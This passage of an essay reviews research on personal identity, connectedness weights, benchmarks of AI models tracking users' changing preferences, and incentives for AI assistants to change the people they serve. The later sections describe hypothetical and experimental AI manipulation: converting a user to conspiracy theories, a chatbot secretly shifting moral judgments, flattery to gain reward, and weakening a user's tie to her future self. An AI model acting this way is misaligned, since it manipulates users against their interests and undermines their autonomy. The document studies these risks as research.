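Alice's *combination* of values could be distinctive even if each value is common, and someone might defend the formula on that basis. But her score would depend largely on how the designer divides up the pattern. Suppose she has 33 independent yes-or-no values, each dividing the world's population in half. There are over eight billion possible combinations, so few people, if any, would share hers. If each value is a separate tile, billions of people have it and Alice gets almost no credit. If the whole combination is one tile, she gets most or all of the credit, but she would lose it all if she changed her mind about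 a single value.

Hendrycks doesn't claim this is the final formula, and he leaves open whether it should cover all information or only psychological contents. He also estimates connectedness for a representative person, giving 0.577 to the person themselves, 0.093 to their spouse, 0.085 to an only child and 0.070 to a close AI companion, assuming the AI is sentient. He calls these estimates illustrative, and they rest on informed guesses about hours of contact and rates of forgetting. They compare different individuals at one time, so an assistant can't use them to decide how much weight to give Alice at 75. On that question, Hendrycks says only that information tends to degrade over time.

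### What people think makes someone the same

Most people seem to disagree with the formula about values. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five experiments on which mental changes make someone seem like a different person. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. They rated their agreement that he was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if he thought and acted as before, 3.7 if he had lost his memories, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

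Another experiment asked people how much someone would change if a pill removed a single trait. A third asked them to imagine meeting an old friend after forty years and to rate how much various changes would affect his true self. In the table, 0 means no change to the person and 100 means a complete change:

| What changes | Pill (209 people) | Old friend (79 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7 | 62.3 |
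| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memories | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Moral traits also ranked first in the other two experiments, about a soul that moves to a new body and a person who is reincarnated.

Strohminger and Nichols think memories matter to people mostly because of their connection to relationships. In the pill experiment, losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53.4, while losing memories of commuting to work scored only 21.7. Both kinds of memory are private, so privacy doesn't explain the difference.

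Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017), in *The Role of Moral Beliefs, Memories, and Preferences in Representations of Identity*, directly compared common and less common moral beliefs. They asked 103 adults how much they would change if a pill altered one thing about them. Widely shared moral beliefs, such as whether murder is wrong, scored 41.5, while controversial ones, such as beliefs about abortion, scored 35.1. Eigenism's formula implies the reverse, since more people hold the shared beliefs. Memories scored 35.5, which was not significantly different from the score for shared moral beliefs, so this study is weaker evidence than the earlier ones that morality matters more to identity than memory does.

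Strohminger (2018) suggests an explanation in *Identity Is Essentially Moral*, arguing that people judge identity mainly to keep track of moral agents rather than to tell individuals apart. If you want to know whether you can still trust an old friend, it matters a great deal whether he has become cruel, even though kindness is common. Shapley mutual information is instead designed to pick out what is unique to an individual.

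Imagined pills and transplants may be a poor guide to how people react to real changes. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Strohminger and Nichols therefore surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses and partners of patients with degenerative brain diseases. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly affects movement. The respondents rated the patient's symptoms and changes in character, and answered four questions about identity, such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. On a scale from 1 (never) to 4 (all the time), the average answers to that question were 2.3 for frontotemporal dementia, 2.0 for Alzheimer's and 1.4 for ALS.

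A statistical model then estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. When moral change was one standard deviation greater, perceived identity change was 0.73 standard deviations greater. Loss of language had a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations, and memory loss had no measurable effect.

This is better evidence than the imagined cases, but the same person rated both the patient's moral traits and identity. A wife who felt she was living with a stranger might have rated her husband as less honest and loyal for that reason. The result for memory is also less clear among the Alzheimer's patients alone. The estimated effect of memory loss in this group was 0.28 and not statistically significant, but 114 patients are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

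The relatives were also judging someone else. In *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, Urminsky and Bartels review studies of how people judge changes in themselves, and report that no single kind of change is consistently the most disruptive. The kind of change matters less than whether the changed feature is causally central, meaning that the person thinks it affects many of their other features. One high-school athlete might feel like a different person after giving up sport, while his teammate might feel that way after leaving school. If this is right, an assistant would need different weights for each user, and a husband's weights for his wife could differ from her own.

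### Measurement or value judgment?

If the average ratings from the old-friend experiment set the weights in Alice's example, her values would get 62.3 / (62.3 + 36.1) = 63% of the total and her memories 37%. The same two later selves would then have very different scores under each method:

| Method | Keeps only the memories | Keeps only the values |
|---|---|---|
| Counting each link equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
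| Eigenism, rescaled so that an unchanged self scores 1 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| Weights from the old-friend ratings | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These differences are large enough to change the assistant's advice. For Aneri, police work became the better choice once her later self's weight passed 0.4. If her later self kept her memories but not her values, an assistant that counted links equally would recommend police work, and one that used the old-friend weights would recommend conservation.

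Whether Alice still remembers her wedding or still opposes the death penalty is a matter of fact, and an assistant can be more or less accurate about it, but how much each should count is a value judgment. The experiments show which changes make someone seem different, but a person can seem different without deserving less weight, so that judgment is still needed. People also disagree about which changes make someone seem different. According to *Investigating the Moral Self*, people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy put less emphasis on morality when they judge identity, and some put no special emphasis on it.

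A designer could let Alice choose the weights. That would respect her priorities, but the weights would then reflect what she cares about as much as how connected she is to her past and future selves.

### Should improvement lower the score?

The evidence is mixed on how disruptive people consider improvement to be. Urminsky and Bartels report that people generally see improvements in themselves as less disruptive than declines, especially when they expected or wanted the change. But in the pill experiment, removing psychopathy, presumably a great improvement, scored 73.6, the highest of the moral traits. *Investigating the Moral Self* also reports that moral change in either direction disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does.

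If the score ignores changes for the better, someone has to decide which changes those are. Present Alice is the obvious judge, but under value weighting this would count her opinion of her future twice, once through her own rating of each option and again by raising the weight of the later selves she approves of.

A connectedness score that treats all change alike can lead to bad advice about well-being. Hendrycks accepts that connectedness may fall when someone grows, and says the change can still be worthwhile if their life goes well enough afterwards, but the gain might have to be large. Suppose therapy would raise Alice's later well-being from 10 to 14 but lower her connectedness to that later self from 0.9 to 0.6, because she would lose many old fears and habits. The weighted value would fall from 9 to 8.4, so an assistant using the score would advise against the therapy. An assistant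 that gave her later well-being full weight would recommend it, without having to decide whether the calmer Alice was a better version of her.

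## Can AI models keep up with a person who changes?

Every formula for connectedness needs data on what Alice was like at two different times, and scoring an option also requires her values or well-being at each time. An assistant would have to infer most of this from conversations and records. Its task has four parts:

| Part | Example | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Know the present stage | What does Alice want from her job now? | Ask her |
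| Notice change | Has she stopped wanting a promotion? | Ask her |
| Reconstruct past stages | What did she want from her career at 30? | Look at what she wrote at 30 |
| Predict future stages | What will she want at 75? | Wait |

An assistant that only follows Alice's present wishes needs the first two. Value weighting needs all four, but welfare weighting mostly doesn't need past stages. Researchers have mainly tested whether models know the present stage and notice change.

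### When nobody announces the change

Li and colleagues built HorizonBench from simulated users, and used their surveys of 160 people to set how often life events change preferences. For each user, a language model generates a series of life events and six months of conversations with an assistant, about as much text as a 400-page book. In one example, a woman who runs a restaurant is going through a breakup and likes the assistant to comfort her with stories and imagery. Over the next two months, her restaurant has a fire and she wins a heritage award, and the simulation changes her preference to step-by-step plans. She tells the assistant about such events but not about her new preference. The night before a radio debate, she asks the assistant to boost her confidence. The model being tested reads the whole history and picks one of five replies. The correct reply gives her three steps for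 the next day, and one of the wrong replies tells a story, which she would have preferred earlier.

The full test has 4,245 questions about 360 users. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of them correctly. Random guessing would get 20% right, and ten of the models scored lower.

Scores can fall below chance because Li and colleagues filtered the questions strictly. They gave each candidate question to five models without the history and kept it only if all five got it wrong, which removed more than 90% of the candidates. Without the filter, a model could do well by choosing the reply most people would like. In the remaining questions, the reply that looks best to a model tends to be wrong, so a model that makes poor use of the history does worse than random guessing. When Li and colleagues also kept questions that only three or four of the five models had missed, average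 accuracy rose by 12 points. The scores therefore don't measure how often a model would misjudge an ordinary user.

The models scored less than three points lower on average when a preference had changed than when it had stayed the same, so most of the difficulty comes from something other than change. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models were above 25%. But the rate was 38.2% on questions written by OpenAI's o3, about a quarter of the total, and close to 25% on those written by the other two question-writing models. The tendency to choose outdated replies may have more to do with how o3 writes than with how models treat users who change.

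Li and colleagues also tried two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 of the questions:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| The full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

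The models often failed to infer the new preference from the event. Trouble finding the evidence doesn't explain this, because removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help. People can usually make the inference when they are shown the relevant messages. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, at least two of three annotators chose the intended new preference in 52 of 60 cases. GPT-6 Astra also had trouble matching a known preference to a reply, since it got half the questions wrong even when the user stated the change outright. Some of the replies may be unclear. When the two newer models read a single reply and named the preference it expressed, they agreed with the official answer about 82% of the time.

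Searching the history for relevant messages made the results worse. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, slightly less often than a random selection of the same size would have. Keyword search can miss the right conversation because it shares few words with the question, as when someone who earlier described a fire asks for a pep talk.

Simulated users can't show whether a model understands how real people change. The idea that these events would make the restaurant owner prefer numbered steps came from a language model, and a real person might have wanted stories more than ever. A model could improve its score by learning to match other language models' predictions about people. The simulated preferences also switch completely from one value to another, so the test can't show whether an assistant would notice a partial change, such as a preference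 that had shifted by a third.

### Knowing about a change and acting on it

Some changes make an old fact about a person irrelevant without contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, breaking a leg. An assistant planning the week's commute should connect the two. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios of this kind and tested each with three queries. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for instance by requesting a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as for help with the commute, that mentions neither fact.

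Half the scenarios involve a direct change, such as signs that a user who lived in Seattle has moved to Portland. In the other half, the change is indirect, as with the broken leg. The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, got 68.0%:

| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, direct / indirect change | CUPMem, direct / indirect change |
|---|---|---|
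| Does the old fact still hold? | 92% / 69% | 91% / 89% |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30% / 14% | 78% / 75% |
| Ordinary request | 71% / 55% | 32% / 43% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when the question was about that fact, but it rarely objected when a request assumed the fact was still true. That second test is a little artificial, because someone with a broken leg is unlikely to claim that she rides every day. CUPMem did worse than Gemini on the ordinary requests, which are closer to what an assistant would face. However, CUPMem ran on GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model that scored only 8.7% overall on its own, so the method might do better on a stronger model.

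When new information arrives, the CUPMem prototype identifies which older memories it makes outdated and marks them as history instead of deleting them. The memory system proposed in *PACMI* (2026) also keeps outdated memories as historical records. An assistant that weights past selves would need such records, because Alice's old preference still correctly describes what she wanted then, even though she now wants something else. HorizonBench counts the old preference only as a mistake. But its generator records each simulated user's preferences over time, so someone could use the same data to ask what a user would have wanted in October.

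Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VitaBench 2.0*, tested whether agents can act on a user's changing preferences when completing tasks. Their 56 simulated users have more than 2,000 preferences in total, and each user gives the agent a series of tasks, such as ordering food or booking travel. Between tasks, the agent sees new conversations and records of searches, orders and reviews, some of them irrelevant or misleading. Preferences appear, disappear or change along the way. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed about 50% of tasks on average over four attempts, but succeeded on all four attempts for only 34% of tasks.

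When Chen and colleagues gave the models each user's true preferences, the average score rose from 46% to only 51% for Claude models and from 44% to 53% for DeepSeek models. So even when these models had the user's current preferences, they left about half the tasks undone. The overall scores combine failures to notice a change with failures to use a preference that never changed, so they are weaker evidence about change than STALE's scores.

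### Changed values or changed answers?

Simulated users change exactly when the simulation changes them, but real people sometimes give a different answer for no lasting reason. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this by asking people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including the years of life they stood to gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs, and sessions were about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions.

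On the repeated pairs, people departed from their most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were less consistent when they found a choice hard or considered many factors. The percentages include reversals both between sessions and within a single session. A session lasted about 22 minutes, too short for people's values to change much, so some of the inconsistency is probably noise.

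Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much each factor counted. They applied the models from different sessions to the same 10,000 random pairs and checked how often the predictions matched. Matches became less frequent as the time between sessions grew, but only weakly (correlation −0.12). Models fitted to 60 noisy answers would differ somewhat even if the person hadn't changed, so only the decline over time suggests real change.

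The 147 people who were relatively stable on both measures relied more and more on the factor that mattered most to them. The 153 who were relatively unstable on both kept using many factors but changed how much weight they gave each one.

When Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group than for the stable one. Part of that difference is unavoidable. If someone answers a question one way 80% of the time and the other way 20%, even the best possible prediction will be wrong 20% of the time. But for the unstable group, errors also became more common as time passed after training, and the increase was significant for three of the four sessions used as training data. Constant noise wouldn't cause that increase, although growing carelessness could.

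Even a clear trend can be hard to interpret. Someone who starts to rely on a single factor may have worked out what they believe, or they may be tired of the kidney questions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, and that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. The same problem affects estimates of connectedness. If an assistant mistakes a careless answer for a new value, it will underestimate Alice's connection to her earlier self and misjudge what she now wants. Testing her twice in two weeks would show roughly how noisy her answers are on average, but not which ones to ignore.

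### Past and future stages

If Alice has used an assistant since she was 30, it may have years of her messages, but it would still have to infer how she would have answered questions that nobody asked her at the time. The closest evidence comes from simulations of living people. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes a study in which Park and colleagues used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to build a simulation of each person. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations that used only demographic facts reached about 70%.

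A long interview at 30 might therefore preserve a useful record of Alice at that age. But the study didn't follow people over time, and its simulations answered more consistently than the people did. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), a since-updated account of the study, reports that simulations running on Claude Opus 5.5 repeated 96% of their answers to a general survey when run again, while the participants repeated 80% of theirs after two weeks. Consistent answers can still be wrong. If an assistant compared a simulated Alice at 30 with a simulated Alice at 40, any lasting errors in either simulation would look like changes in Alice.

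The order of events in a life seems easier to recover. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. When they removed the dates from a person's life events, the model put about 96% of pairs of events in the right order. It was also three times as good as the best alternative at predicting which event would come next and when. But someone could predict that Alice will probably retire at 64 without knowing what she will care about afterwards.

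Tests of whether models can predict a person's later answers give much weaker results. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. The study gave models what people had reported before 2023 and asked the models to predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On questions from the panel's regular surveys, GPT-5.4 got 47.8% exactly right with no personal information, 50.7% with facts such as age and income, and 53.1% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The earlier answers came from one-off surveys on other topics, so the study mostly tested inferring one opinion from others rather than forecasting change. The models did worst on people with unusual patterns of answers. An assistant with the same weakness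 might assume that Alice at 75 has the opinions of a typical 75-year-old.

Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, tested whether a simulation could predict changes in people's survey answers. They asked 1,034 American adults the same five questions about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. On each question, between 68% and 85% of people gave the same answer after four weeks, so an assistant that always predicted no change would usually have been right. The simulation, based on the first survey, predicted very well how gaps between groups would change, such as those between Democrats and Republicans or people with and without shares. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in these gaps was 0.93. For individuals, after allowing for where each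 person started, it was 0.089, which was better than chance but explained less than 1% of the differences in how people changed.

The simulation also had news from the weeks between the surveys, including an election and a fall in share prices. An assistant that forecasts Alice's future won't have future news. Her values might be easier to predict than economic confidence, which depends more on the news than most values do. But over longer periods, people's circumstances are also hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) used earlier surveys of families to predict 484 outcomes in the study's fifteenth year. Its models predicted most of them poorly and did little better than a simple procedure.

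### Can a model learn the weights?

Models usually learn to predict something from examples that include the right answer. Researchers can collect such examples for people's values by asking the same people the same questions for years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls for long-term data of this kind on people who use AI systems. The controlled studies it describes lasted three to twelve weeks, so the data an assistant would need for Alice's next forty years is a long way off, though it is possible to collect.

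No dataset gives the right connectedness weights, and it is hard to see how one could. A researcher can wait until Alice is 75 and find out what she values, but nothing that happens by then will show that her connectedness weight at 35 should have been 0.2 rather than 0.4.

An assistant could try to infer the weights from people's choices. If Aneri follows the formula and chooses police work over conservation, her later self must have a weight above 0.4. Many choices like this would narrow the range, but only if the assistant already knew how strongly her later self would feel. The formula multiplies the weight by the later ratings, so a weight of 0.6 with later ratings of 10 for police work and 5 for conservation leads to the same choice as a weight of 0.3 with later ratings of 20 and 10. If the assistant has to infer both the weight and the scale of the later ratings from her choices, no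 number of choices will be enough to determine either one.

Developers could instead ask thousands of people how much their future selves should count, and train a model to predict the answers. The model could probably do this reasonably well, but the answers would depend on people's stage of life when asked. Alice might answer differently at 35 and at 75. Someone would therefore have to decide whose judgments should set the weights, and the model's accuracy wouldn't show whether that decision was right.

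Even with exact weights, the advice would depend heavily on the forecasts. If Aneri's later self has a weight of 0.5, police work scores 8 and conservation scores 7.5. If the assistant instead predicts that she will come to rate police work at 8 rather than 10, the score for police work falls to 7, below conservation. For now, better predictions of how the job would change her would improve the assistant's advice more than a more precise weight would.

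## Would such an assistant gain by changing the person?

An assistant that predicts how police work would change Aneri may also help cause that change, because she may follow its advice. If its score depends on who she becomes, it has an *influence incentive*, meaning that its objective gives it a reason to change the person it serves. The assistant that soothed Alice's worries about her diet instead of helping her eat better had this incentive. Connectedness weights reduce this incentive in some cases, but they also create new ones, because an assistant can change the weights as well as the person's opinions.

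### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study these incentives by adapting the Markov decision process, a standard model in AI research. In the standard model, a system takes an action at each step, the world moves to a new state, and one fixed reward function assigns a value to the step. Their *dynamic-reward* model has a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both the world and the person, so the model has to specify the following probability:

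**P(next world state, next cognitive state | current world state, current cognitive state, action)**

Influence here means any change from the cognitive states the person would have gone through if the AI had always done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it would cause such a change. The definition covers accidental side effects as well as deliberate manipulation.

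In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step. This turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his original views as soon as the AI does nothing. The original Bob rates a step of conspiracy theories at −100, and the converted Bob rates it at +100. We assume a step in which the AI does nothing is worth 0. If Bob rates each step by the values he holds at the time, the first step of conspiracy theories scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so from the third step on, converting him has a higher total than doing nothing.

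Now suppose the assistant gives the converted Bob a connectedness weight of c, measured from the original Bob. Over n steps, converting him scores −100 + c × 100 × (n − 1), which is positive once c × (n − 1) is greater than 1. The result also depends on the assumption about doing nothing, so the last column shows what happens if the original Bob values each step of being left alone at 10:

| Weight on the converted Bob | Conversion pays from (doing nothing worth 0) | Conversion pays from (doing nothing worth 10) |
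|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 3 | step 3 |
| 0.5 | step 4 | step 4 |
| 0.2 | step 7 | step 13 |
| 0.1 | step 12 | never |

In the middle column, a low weight only delays the conversion. Even a weight of 0.01 would protect Bob only until step 102, less than four months if each step is a day. A realistic weight would be much higher. A man who adopts conspiracy theories keeps most of his memories, habits and attachments, so his connectedness might be 0.8, and conversion would again produce a net gain from the third step.

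The last entry in the table is "never" because the converted Bob's steps are worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 each, the same as leaving the original Bob alone, so the assistant never makes up the initial loss from converting him. That loss happens only once, so over a long period only the averages matter. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases with no randomness, in which the AI can change the person once and can't reverse the change. If the person's average rating would be higher after the change than the best average the AI could achieve without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change. Adding a weight multiplies the later average by c, so that average must be higher for the system to make the change, but a high enough average will still lead it to do so.

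An assistant might even change someone in a way that they oppose both before and after. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Influence raises these ratings to 25 and 20, so the person still prefers to be left alone. But an AI that adds up the ratings as they occur will keep influencing them, because 20 per step is more than 5. If the ratings in the second state are multiplied by a connectedness weight, the AI will still keep influencing the person over a long enough period when the weight is above 0.25.

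In these calculations, each self rates only the steps it lives through, as in welfare weighting. Value weighting protects Bob better because each self rates the whole plan. The original Bob objects to conspiracy theories even for a future in which he believes them, so he rates n steps at −100n, while the converted Bob rates them at +100n. If the converted Bob's rating has weight c, the total is −100n + c × 100n, which is negative at every weight below 1, no matter how many steps the assistant has. But this protection fails if the assistant can also affect how strongly the converted Bob feels. At a weight of 0.5, it would need to make him just over twice as enthusiastic as the original Bob was opposed.

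### Eight objectives

The connectedness formula lies between two of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. If all the weight is on the present self, and that self rates everything to come, the formula becomes their *initial reward*. If every self has a weight of 1 and rates only its own period, it becomes *real-time reward*. None of the eight avoids both unwanted influence and excessive caution:

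| Objective | Whose evaluations count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each step, the self who exists then | Given enough steps, the AI converts Bob |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Converting Bob pays even with only one step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | The AI may still push the person into a life they will hate |
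| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the AI may not alter the person's natural course | In most of the examples, the AI can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for one step only | The AI serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designer considers correct | The designer has to know which self that is |
| ParetoUD | Every self the AI could bring about, each with a veto | The AI can often only do nothing |

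Initial reward can be unsafe even though an AI that serves only the person's original values has nothing to gain from replacing them. Carroll and colleagues show this with Derek, a character adapted from Parfit, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet he will dislike it, rating each further step at −10, but the AI will keep him at it for the sake of a goal he no longer has. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

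Making the AI plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. An AI that looks only one step ahead can't gain from converting Bob under real-time reward, because the first step loses 100 in reward. But it will choose clickbait, which people enjoy at first before becoming disillusioned with all its recommendations. An AI that plans further ahead will avoid the clickbait, as YouTube hoped when it experimented with longer planning, but it may find slower ways to influence people that increase its reward later.

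Some of these objectives resemble those developers already use. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to real-time reward. Developers usually train chatbots on the judgments of people who have just read their answers, which is closer to final reward. A chatbot trained this way can gain reward by flattering its readers or sounding more certain than it should.

### Gaining by changing the weight

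Carroll and colleagues' objectives don't include connectedness weights. Adding these weights gives an assistant something else to manipulate. Suppose Alice rates her present life at 6, and her assistant can affect how she develops. If it keeps her much as she is, her later self will have a connectedness of 0.9 to her present self and will rate her life at 5. If it helps her become very different, the connectedness will be 0.3 and her later self will rate her life at 9.

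| | Plain sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| She stays close | 6 + 0.9 × 5 = 10.5 | 10.5 / 1.9 = 5.5 |
| She grows apart | 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 8.7 | 8.7 / 1.3 = 6.7 |

An assistant that uses the plain sum will keep her from a life she would enjoy much more. The weighted average, which Pettigrew uses, avoids this mistake.

Neither method works if Alice's later life will be bad. Suppose she will develop a painful illness and rate her life at −8 whatever the assistant does. If she stays closely connected to her later self, the sum is 6 + 0.9 × (−8) = −1.2 and the average is −0.6. If the connection weakens, the sum is 6 + 0.3 × (−8) = 3.6 and the average is 2.8. Both methods therefore reward the assistant for weakening the connection, although this does not reduce her pain. The assistant might encourage her to move to a new city, find new friends and stop looking at old photographs, all of which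 could look like ordinary help.

The same incentive exists in less extreme cases. If the assistant can't change how good Alice's later life will be, the plain sum rewards it for strengthening her tie to that life whenever the life is worth more than 0, and for weakening it whenever the life is worth less. The weighted average rewards strengthening the tie only if her later life will be better than her present one, which is worth 6. If her later life will be worth 4, the average is 5.1 if she stays close to it and 5.5 if she grows apart from it. So an assistant that uses the average would gain by weakening most people's ties to an old age that they would find pleasant but slightly worse than middle age.

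If the assistant bases the weight on how close Alice feels to her future self, it can change the weight even more easily, because a chat with a simulated future self can strengthen that feeling.

### Can assistants change what people value?

These incentives matter only if an assistant can change people, and recent experiments suggest that chatbots can, at least for a while. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below.

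When the chatbot argued for strictness, average ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, they fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings hardly changed after neutral conversations about other acts. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably didn't notice that it was persuading them.

High and low ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant. "Moral values" also overstates what changed, since participants re-rated the same acts they had discussed, and the effect on how much punishment they wanted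 was inconsistent.

An assistant could have some effect on a person's priorities even without secret instructions. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots were told to help them think without recommending a decision, and the instructions mentioned no values. The control group read a fixed set of considerations that the same models had written. The chatbot users then put 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight on personal interests, relative to social ones, than the control group did. Most of the difference came from values concerned with personal success and status. The difference had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

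This fading is not very reassuring, because an assistant that Alice talks to every day could keep renewing a short-lived effect. Bob also returns to his original views as soon as the AI stops influencing him, but the AI still gains by converting him because it can influence him again at every step.

Some evidence suggests that AI can also change how people see themselves. Rahman and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people's descriptions of their own personality moved towards a chatbot's traits. In another experiment, people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence an AI adviser expressed and stayed there when they later made decisions alone. If an assistant measured connectedness from Alice's descriptions of herself, changes like these would alter the weights.

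People may also come to prefer the assistant itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made that choice immediately afterwards, so the preference may not have lasted. If it did last, an assistant whose score depended on Alice's later satisfaction could gain by teaching her to prefer the kind of support it could give.

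None of these experiments trained an AI on connectedness weights. They are evidence that the influence is possible, but not that an assistant would learn to use it.

### Three remedies

A designer could fix the weights according to how the person would have changed without the AI. This works well for Alice's illness. If her connectedness to her later self would be 0.9 without the AI, the assistant has to use 0.9 whatever it does, so it gains nothing by estranging her from that self.

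But the same remedy makes things worse for Bob. Without the AI he would hardly change over a few days, so his natural weight might be 0.95. If the assistant applies that weight to the converted Bob, conversion becomes worthwhile for the assistant at the third step instead of the twelfth. Bob had some protection because his weight fell when the AI changed him, and the remedy removes that protection.

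The designer could also take the ratings from the self that Bob would naturally have become. The assistant would then leave Bob alone, but it might push Derek into poetry. It would also overlook good changes. If the assistant helped Alice take up the piano and she came to love it, her enjoyment would count for little, because the ratings would come from an Alice who had never learned to play.

Nobody can observe how Alice would have developed without an assistant she has used for ten years. It also isn't clear what "without" means, since she might have used a different assistant or asked her sister for advice instead.

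A second remedy is to forbid the assistant from influencing the person at all. But Carroll and colleagues point out that some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to influence people. A strict ban would also rule out much ordinary help, because even booking Alice a trip to Japan may give her a lasting taste for Japanese food.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose limiting influence instead of banning it. They would set a maximum for how far an AI may move a person's preferences from a baseline, both in total and at each step. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, what a human tutor would do. The limit compares the *average* preferences that two policies would lead to, so it can miss large changes. If an assistant were equally likely to make Alice much more religious or much less so, the average might not move, although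 she would change a great deal. Measuring how far each possible outcome is from the baseline would fix this. Choosing the size of the limit seems harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave that open. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for someone who would become addicted if left alone.

The third remedy, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The AI may follow a policy only if every self it could bring about rates that policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for one self without being worse for another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but they and the present Taylor all think staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

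This rule requires neither connectedness weights nor a common scale for different selves' ratings. It protects Bob because the original Bob has a veto. But the AI can do very little when selves disagree. For example, if Aneri would otherwise take the conservation job, the AI is not allowed to encourage her to join the police, because she now rates police work lower.

The rule also gives a veto to every cognitive state that *some* policy could produce, including selves who may never exist. The conspiracy theorist Bob can therefore block a plan even if the AI doesn't intend to create him. For example, if Bob would like a reliable news summary but the conspiracy theorist would hate it, the AI is not allowed to offer it. A more capable assistant could turn Bob into more kinds of people, so it would face more vetoes and could do even less for him. Restricting the vetoes to selves that could arise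 by acceptable means would solve this, but the designer would then have to say which means are acceptable.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Carroll and colleagues show that we can't answer that from the ratings alone. They compare Bob to Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she is energetic she will be glad of it and want more. In their model, her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, so any rule based only on the numbers will give the wrong answer in one of the cases.

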